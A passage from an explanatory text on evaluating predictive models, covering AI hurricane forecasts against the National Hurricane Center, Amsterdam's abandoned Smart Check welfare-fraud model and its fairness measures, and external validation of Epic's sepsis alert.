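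More recent results look better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. It found that the operational AI models outperformed the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based system by more near cyclones than across the globe. This is compatible with the FourCastNet experiment, in which the full version forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. It is still uncertain how a model would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data.

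Developers can give rare storms extra weight in training, but only if the data contain some. They could also train the model on artificial storms, although there are no observations to check them against. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, took Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would send it west into the American coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

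Kate Musgrave, a Colorado State University researcher who evaluates AI hurricane models, told KIOS in *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) that earlier AI models captured intensity poorly, and that Google DeepMind's did well because its developers added data on how past hurricanes had developed. Her explanation fits the FourCastNet results, though the comparison between DeepMind's model and earlier ones isn't a controlled test. The US National Hurricane Center worked with DeepMind on the model and began using it in 2025.

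### How the Center makes and scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, a forecaster at the Center predicts the storm's position and wind strength at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. The forecast comes out three hours after its nominal starting time. Results from the main American physics-based model take about four hours to arrive, so the forecaster uses the model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

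She compares several models, along with consensus aids that combine them. Some aids take a plain average, while others weight each model by its past performance and correct its usual biases. Averaging helps most when models make different mistakes, and doesn't help if they are all wrong in the same way. If two forecasts have independent errors of the same typical size, their average has an error about 29% smaller. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, which is a good reason to consult both.

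After the season, the Center compares every forecast with the "best track", its final reconstruction of where each storm went and how strong it was. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains that an average error is not enough, because some storms are easier to forecast than others. The Center therefore also compares its error with that of a deliberately simple baseline. For tracks, the baseline uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the present state of the atmosphere.

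skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, official forecasts made two days ahead missed the storm's position by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, and the baseline missed by 190.6. The skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6 = 72.0%. A perfect forecast would score 100%, one that matched the baseline would score zero, and a worse one would score below zero.

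The 2025 intensity forecasts show why the baseline matters. Skill two days ahead rose slightly, from 39.4% over the previous five years to 40.7%, even though the average official error grew by 37%, to 13.7 knots. The storms were unusually hard to predict, so the baseline's error grew by 40%, to 23.1 knots.

For rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, the Center also uses a score designed for rare events:

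critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The formula leaves out the many occasions when nobody predicted rapid intensification and none occurred. Only about 10% of the Atlantic forecasts in 2025 involved it, but a forecaster who never predicted it would score zero. The Center scored higher than the models it compared itself with from 2023 to 2025, but DeepMind's model was in use only in 2025.

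### DeepMind's model against the official forecast

Cangialosi and colleagues compared the official forecasts with DeepMind's on the same occasions. Each cell below gives the average official error first and DeepMind's second.

| Time ahead | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | Atlantic intensity (knots) | Eastern Pacific intensity (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
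| 1 day | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 2 days | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 days | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 4 days | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 5 days | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

The model generally predicted storm tracks more accurately than the forecasters did. Its error was 18% smaller three days ahead in the Atlantic and 27% smaller four days ahead in the eastern Pacific, though the forecasters were slightly better five days ahead in the Atlantic. The two predicted intensity about equally well in the Atlantic, but the forecasters were better at every interval in the eastern Pacific. The samples are small, with only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts at five days, many of them for the same few storms.

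The forecasters could consult DeepMind's output, and on tracks they would usually have done better to copy it. They may have done worse partly because they blended it with other forecasts. An equal average of two forecasts with independent errors beats the better one only when the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, the European Centre's physics-based model had about 1.5 times DeepMind's error, and the American one about 1.9 times. But the forecasters learned this only after the season, and giving a new model most of the weight from the start would have been risky.

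The scoring is not fully independent of the model, because Google's citation for the scientific paper on it lists two co-authors, John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who also helped write the verification report. However, the errors are distances between published forecasts and the best track, which leaves little room for favouritism.

The model also did well in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives preliminary figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center and another co-author of the paper. DeepMind's track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were smaller than the Center's, by as much as 30% five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and one of the weighted consensus aids did best.

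In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. Conventional models first predicted a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Isaias was the only one of the Atlantic's ten named storms to become a hurricane (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026), so most of the year's evidence on hurricanes comes from the Pacific.

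### Why the Center keeps a human forecast

Hogsett gives "a resounding 'no'" to the question of whether AI will replace forecasters. He says that no model is perfect, and that experts have to understand each model's strengths and weaknesses and give the public a coherent account of the risk. He also says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but according to the Center's own figures, published a month later, at least one model was more skilful at forecasting tracks in 2025.

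Dan Brown, who heads the Center's hurricane operations, gives a more specific reason in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). A forecaster examines live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, which he says an algorithm does not do. Twelve-hour forecasts, which depend most on the storm's present state, offer some support for this. In the Atlantic, the official intensity error at that range was 6.1 knots and DeepMind's was 7.1.

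The Center also values consistency. A forecast that swings back and forth every six hours makes it hard to decide whether to evacuate, so forecasters change theirs gradually and accept some loss of accuracy. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the Center had settled on the right track sooner. But in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the Center's director, Michael Brennan, says his forecasters relied on DeepMind for that storm partly because the AI models were changing less from run to run than the physics-based ones.

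Average errors are a poor measure of how much a forecaster helps when a storm is unlike those in the model's training data. Someone who had only the forecasts from the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms would have expected Lee to be a moderate Category 3 hurricane and had no sign that the forecast was wrong. A forecaster with a physics-based model and a pressure reading from an aircraft could have noticed the error. But she would also have to be willing to overrule a model that is usually more accurate than she is, and people are not always good at judging when to do that. The Center's forecasters were right to stay close to the output of DeepMind's model for Isaias, starting with their first advisory.

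## Amsterdam's trial of a model to select welfare applications for investigation

When somebody applies for welfare benefits in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to the city's investigators if something looks wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. In more than half of these investigations they find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model meant to replace caseworkers in selecting applications for investigation and to select them more accurately. The city tried the model on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

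The city wanted to investigate fewer people and to reject a higher share of those it investigated. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. It also wanted to avoid bias, because Dutch governments had a bad record with such systems. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

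Most of these details come from *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's copy of an article that MIT Technology Review produced with the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters wrote tests, which city staff ran on the real data, and received only totals. They therefore had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

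### The model and its training data

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable additive model like the later pneumonia model. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1 and flagged those above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy".

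The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the people in these data were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the label depended partly on the judgement of whoever assigned it.

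Researchers call labels like these selective because an earlier decision determines who gets one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial. Similarly, in Amsterdam, nobody learned what an investigator would have found in the applications that caseworkers let through.

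This can mislead a model. For example, two groups of applicants might make serious errors equally often, but caseworkers might investigate group A only on strong grounds and group B on weaker ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with a serious error | 50 | 50 |
| People investigated | 50 | 100 |
| Errors found | 30 | 30 |
| People investigated without cause | 20 | 70 |
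| Share of records labelled "investigation-worthy" | 60% | 30% |

The records make group A look twice as risky as group B, although 5% of each group made an error. A model can learn this difference without receiving the group as an input if other inputs, such as the number of addresses, differ between the groups. The model would then be unfair to group A, even though the caseworkers were unfair to group B.

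Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, warned of bias in the other direction. If caseworkers had wrongly found fault with applicants from one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to associate that group with more fraud. Both biases might be present at once, and no one can tell from the records alone which is larger.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, say that standard statistical adjustments for a skewed sample often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything relevant. These adjustments typically give extra weight to rare kinds of record, but if caseworkers always let a certain kind of application through, the sample has no records of that kind to weight.

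The city could have obtained better labels by investigating a random sample of applicants, but that would have meant investigating people whom nobody suspected, which it wanted to do less often. Until 2007, it had visited every applicant at home.

### Four ways to measure unfairness

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and men 14% more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

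"More often" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for this first version of the model from the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
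| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. The last one suggests that it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because their flags were more likely to be wrong.

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly and thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The measure also has a practical advantage, which the city doesn't seem to have mentioned, because calculating it requires only the size of each group and the results for flagged people. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged people had done nothing wrong. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that, in general, nobody can determine such measures for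 the whole population from selective labels without further assumptions. In this case the assumption was that an unflagged application was sound if caseworkers had also seen no reason to investigate it.

The false positive share can understate the gap between groups for applicants who have done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants had a false positive share about 1.3 times that of Dutch applicants. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants.

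No choice of threshold or weights would have removed every gap. If *w* is the share of a group that really is investigation-worthy, then

false positive rate = sensitivity × FDR / (1 − FDR) × *w* / (1 − *w*)

where FDR is the false discovery rate. If two groups have different values of *w* but the same sensitivity and false discovery rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives or finds nobody at all. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, but somebody still has to decide which of the remaining gaps matters most.

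### Reweighting the records

The developers tried to correct the bias by changing how much each training record counted. Kamiran and Calders, two computer scientists, described the standard version of this method in 2012. Each record gets the weight

(share of records in its group × share of records with its label) / share of records with both

The invented example has 150 records, of which 50 come from group A and 60 have the label "investigation-worthy". If group and label were unrelated, 20 records (50 × 60 / 150) would come from group A and have that label. There are 30, so each of them gets a weight of 20/30, or about 0.67.

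| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, investigation-worthy | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Group A, not investigation-worthy | 20 | 1.50 | 30 |
| Group B, investigation-worthy | 30 | 1.33 | 40 |
| Group B, not investigation-worthy | 70 | 0.86 | 60 |

The training algorithm now counts an error on a record with weight 1.5 as one and a half errors. In the weighted data, 40% of each group is investigation-worthy, so the model is less likely to score group A's typical inputs higher.

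This is right in the example only because the two groups make errors equally often. If group A had made more errors, the same weights would have hidden the difference. The weighted share of 40% is also far above the true 5%.

Amsterdam reweighted the training data by nationality and retrained the model. Among applicants who warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for people whose applications were sound. On the earlier applications, the retrained model had almost the same false positive share for both groups. In internal tests, it also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

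The city did not try to correct other biases, and had not checked whether the model treated parents differently. Lighthouse Reports found that the first version wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that reweighting widened the gap. The gap probably widened because nationality was not an input. The new weights could change the scores of non-Western applicants only by changing how the model treated inputs such as addresses or assets, which also changed the scores of everyone else with similar inputs.

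### Approval from experts and objections from welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and the results of most of the city's own tests were favorable. According to the model's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register, it could pick out applications for investigation better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The page now gives the model's status as "out of use", but still lists these advantages.

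The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, disagreed. City staff presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. In March 2022, two months before the city's analysts found the bias in the first version, the council called for an end to the project. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections:

- Inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory.
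- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its residents without enough openness or democratic control.

The developers acted on the first objection by removing age and reducing the number of inputs, but they could not answer the second by improving the model. The council said that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and argued that looking for something so rare did not justify scoring everyone. With fraud that rare, most flags would be wrong even from a fairly accurate model, as in the earlier example of the clinic. The 3% figure doesn't fit Smart Check exactly, because the model was meant to find applications with errors, including honest ones.

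Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right, but the members had also identified a discriminatory input, which the developers then removed.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the reweighting. A model that treats women and men equally, and migrants and non-migrants equally, can still be unfair to migrant women. The city could test for that too, but the model might still be biased against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further split leaves fewer people in each group, so a real bias becomes harder to tell from chance.

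Amsterdam's elected city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### The live pilot

The pilot took place in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. If it flagged one, an employee checked whether it needed investigating, a second employee investigated, and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias. These steps gave applicants some protection against a wrongful rejection, but only the first employee could prevent a needless investigation, which the city also wanted to avoid.

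According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. It also had new biases. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of what the first version had done.

Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account of the city's final evaluation. It says that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. One reason for caution is that, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with.

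Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. The model's scores were too high for live applicants because over half of the people in its training data were investigation-worthy. If the share was half in training and 7% among live applicants, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and the true share is unknown. Whatever the true share, a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

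The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting had balanced the groups in the old data, and the new applicants may have differed from the old ones in ways that made the correction too strong. Chance may also have contributed. If the 1,600 applicants had been half women and half men, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. With twice as many wrong flags, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

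De Koning wanted another 12 months to test and improve the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped it because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### The caseworkers' own bias

The city went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. It knew they were biased too, because it had measured their decisions while developing the model, which few organisations do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

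That is the opposite of the first version's pattern, even though the model had learned from the city's investigations. One possible reason, suggested by the invented example, is that caseworkers investigated women and Dutch applicants on weaker grounds. The records would then contain more cases from these groups in which nothing was wrong, and the model would learn that they were low risk. In the pilot, however, the reweighted model's errors affected the same groups as the caseworkers' errors.

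Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds the decision to stop difficult because it also meant returning to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

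One reason to be stricter with a model than with a caseworker is that a model applies the same mistake to every application, whereas a strict caseworker affects only some applicants. Henk Kroon, who helps people on benefits, also fears that officials would use the model to avoid responsibility and make errors harder to correct. These are reasons to test a model carefully before using it, but they do not make the caseworkers fair. Smart Check was stopped because nobody could be certain that it did not discriminate, and nobody could have been certain of that about the caseworkers either.

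### Whether the city should have built it

The outcome was arguably a success for checking. The city published what it was doing, tested the model against its own staff, tried it on a limited number of people and stopped when the results were poor. No similar checks stopped the algorithm in the child care scandal, and officials went on making false accusations for six years. The pilot was the most important check in Amsterdam, since the model had already passed the tests on old applications and the outside reviews. The pilot worked because somebody was looking at the results and had the authority to end the project, although some of the applicants the model wrongly flagged may have been investigated.

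De Zwart thinks the city used every recommended tool on something "fundamentally a bad idea". He thinks it is wrong to judge people by data on past behaviour when nobody can really predict what they will do. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, distrusted the project from the start, though she agrees that the existing system also discriminates.

Even if the pilot had shown Smart Check flagging fewer people and treating every group equally, the council could still have objected that scoring all applicants to find a few bad applications was disproportionate. People can reasonably disagree about that, so it is a matter for elected politicians. Amsterdam's audit office had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a report for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, recounts that the office found the city's executive was leaving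 difficult decisions about whether to use certain algorithms to others, although these were political choices. The executive replied that October in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), promising to approve high-risk algorithms itself and to discuss with the council how far it could rule out bias. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check the next month.

De Zwart has suggested that the city build a model to find people who are entitled to benefits but have never applied. The labels for this model would also be selective, because the city has checked entitlement only for people who applied. But a wrong flag might mean an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

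## A sepsis alarm tested again in the hospitals that use it

Amsterdam stopped its model after it had scored about 1,600 applications. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis at their hospital. Epic Systems, which makes the model, released a second version in 2022 that researchers have since tested in hospitals too.

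Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment with fluids and antibiotics saves lives, but Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says it is often unclear whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing. Epic's sepsis model can read new measurements and test results as they arrive because many American hospitals keep their patients' records in Epic's software. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

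### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Epic built the first version, a form of logistic regression, from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

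The number of alerts in the Michigan test can be calculated from figures in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The test covered 38,455 stays, 6.6% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%.

- Stays with sepsis: 38,455 × 6.6% ≈ 2,540
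- True alerts: 2,540 × 33% ≈ 840, which leaves about 1,700 missed cases (67%)
- False alerts: 35,915 × 17% ≈ 6,100
- Stays with an alert: 840 + 6,100 = 6,940, or 18% of all stays
- PPV: 840 / 6,940 ≈ 12%

Doctors would therefore have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had picked patients at random, they would have had to examine about 15, so an alert less than doubled their chance of finding a case.

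Epic objected that the researchers had used a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to assess many patients, and had not tuned the model, as a hospital should before using it, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases that the model already missed. It would not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger, and Epic built local tuning into the next version.

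### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Singh blamed the labels used to train the model. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, although departments and hospitals bill differently. It had also set the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

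Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. A patient on antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, so this improves the test score, but the doctor already suspected an infection when ordering the drugs and learns little from a later alert. Somebody reading the model could easily overlook this shortcut because treating antibiotics as a sign of sepsis looks reasonable, whereas any doctor would see a problem with treating asthma as a sign of low risk.

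Researchers can test for it by discarding every score produced after treatment began. When another Michigan team did this, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) compares this to a coin toss.

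Differences in how sepsis was labeled probably explain some of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. Dutta and colleagues mention a test by Cull and colleagues that used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. A hospital that checked the model against diagnosis codes could have concluded that Epic's figures were right. Singh himself said that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis and that its analysis was not wrong.

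Cull and colleagues also reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alert was introduced. This is the best evidence that version 1 helped patients, but it is weak, because if a campaign against sepsis leads staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients falls even if no lives are saved.

The model's performance also varied by hospital, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine hospitals that Patel and colleagues list. The two lowest values came from the hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of stays, and the two highest from hospitals where it affected 4% to 5%. A difference in prevalence alone would leave the AUROC about the same. But Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the hospitals where the model did worse also had more patients with cancer or several illnesses.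 These patients can look very ill without having sepsis, which makes them harder to tell apart from patients who have it.

Patel and colleagues pooled the three studies of the sepsis model that met their criteria, all of which tested version 1, and got an AUROC of 0.65. Another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, had an AUROC of 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the research concerned its first-generation models and that hospitals can now tune the sepsis model locally. That is true, but in May 2025 Epic reported that 125 healthcare organisations were still using version 1, while 78 were using version 2.

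The AUROC at Michigan was at least 0.13 lower than Epic's figures, which is a large drop compared with similar models. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when intensive care patients will get worse. Only 84 of the studies included a test at another hospital. The AUROC was 0.037 lower there on average, and it fell by more than 0.05 in about half of those 84. Most of these tests used the same two public American datasets, so they are a limited guide to what happens elsewhere.

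### Version 2 in four health systems

Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on a research definition called Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, they count a patient as having sepsis if doctors order a culture (a lab test for microbes) and give antibiotics, and the patient's organs begin to fail at around the same time.

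Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including Michigan. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. The researchers collected data from when each system began using version 2, and they kept version 1 running in the background for comparison. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

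| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and threshold. For the same patients and the same definition of sepsis, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%.

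A hospital can't simply copy another's alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A hospital where the model ranks patients better can also have a larger share of false alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if standard blood count results are not yet available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition during that time, so the researchers excluded them. If none of them had a usable warning, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

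Version 2 seems to depend much less on what doctors already suspect, though the question isn't completely settled. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. They found no loss under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order.

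The labels still depend on whom doctors treat. A patient whose sepsis nobody treats counts as not having it, much as Amsterdam never learned about errors in applications that nobody investigated. An alert can also cause a false sepsis label if it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect less likely.

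The difference between sites probably comes partly from who visits them. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins before patients arrive than sepsis that begins in hospital, where patients are often already very ill. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Almost none of them had sepsis, and most would have been easy to rank below somebody seriously ill. The AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

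Sepsis Watch, a model that Duke Health developed, kept its performance in a different health system. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, with an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. A sepsis model can therefore work well outside the health system where it was developed, though results from emergency departments do not show that it would do as well on hospital wards.

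### Scoring each patient or each prediction

An AUROC compares cases with non-cases, so researchers have to decide what counts as one case. A patient who stays for three days gets almost 300 scores from the Epic model. Most researchers reduce these to one result per hospitalization by taking the highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Tufts Medicine near Boston, compares this method with evaluating each prediction separately.

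The researchers used 31,951 hospitalizations from 2024, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. For the first method, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients without sepsis. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. For the second method, they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62.

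Taking the highest score can make a model look better than it is. Suppose, for example, that four patients each get one score an hour and a score of 25 or more raises an alert.

- Patient A has six hours of high scores on her first day. Her scores then drop, but on the third day they are high again for five of the eight hours before she develops sepsis.
- Patient B has four hours of high scores and never develops sepsis.
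- Patients C and D go home after a few hours with low scores.

| | One result per patient | One result per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 1 | 5 |
| Missed cases | 0 | 3 |
| False alerts | 1 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 62.5% |
| PPV | 50% | 33% |

The per-patient method leaves out the six alerts on patient A's first day, although a nurse would have had to respond to them. It also leaves out the three hours just before sepsis when her score was low. Researchers can choose the right eight hours only because they know when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows.

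The length of a stay also affects the highest score. A program that produced a random score every 15 minutes would give a patient with sepsis 32 scores in the eight hours that count. Someone without sepsis who left after 4.7 hours, the median at Tufts, would get about 19. Each of these 51 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the patient with sepsis would have the highest score 32/51, or 63%, of the time, and the program would appear to rank the two patients better than chance. A patient without sepsis who stayed for 30 hours would get about 120 scores and would usually have the highest one, so the overall effect depends on the mix of stays. Tuttle and colleagues argue that in practice the method tends to make models look better.

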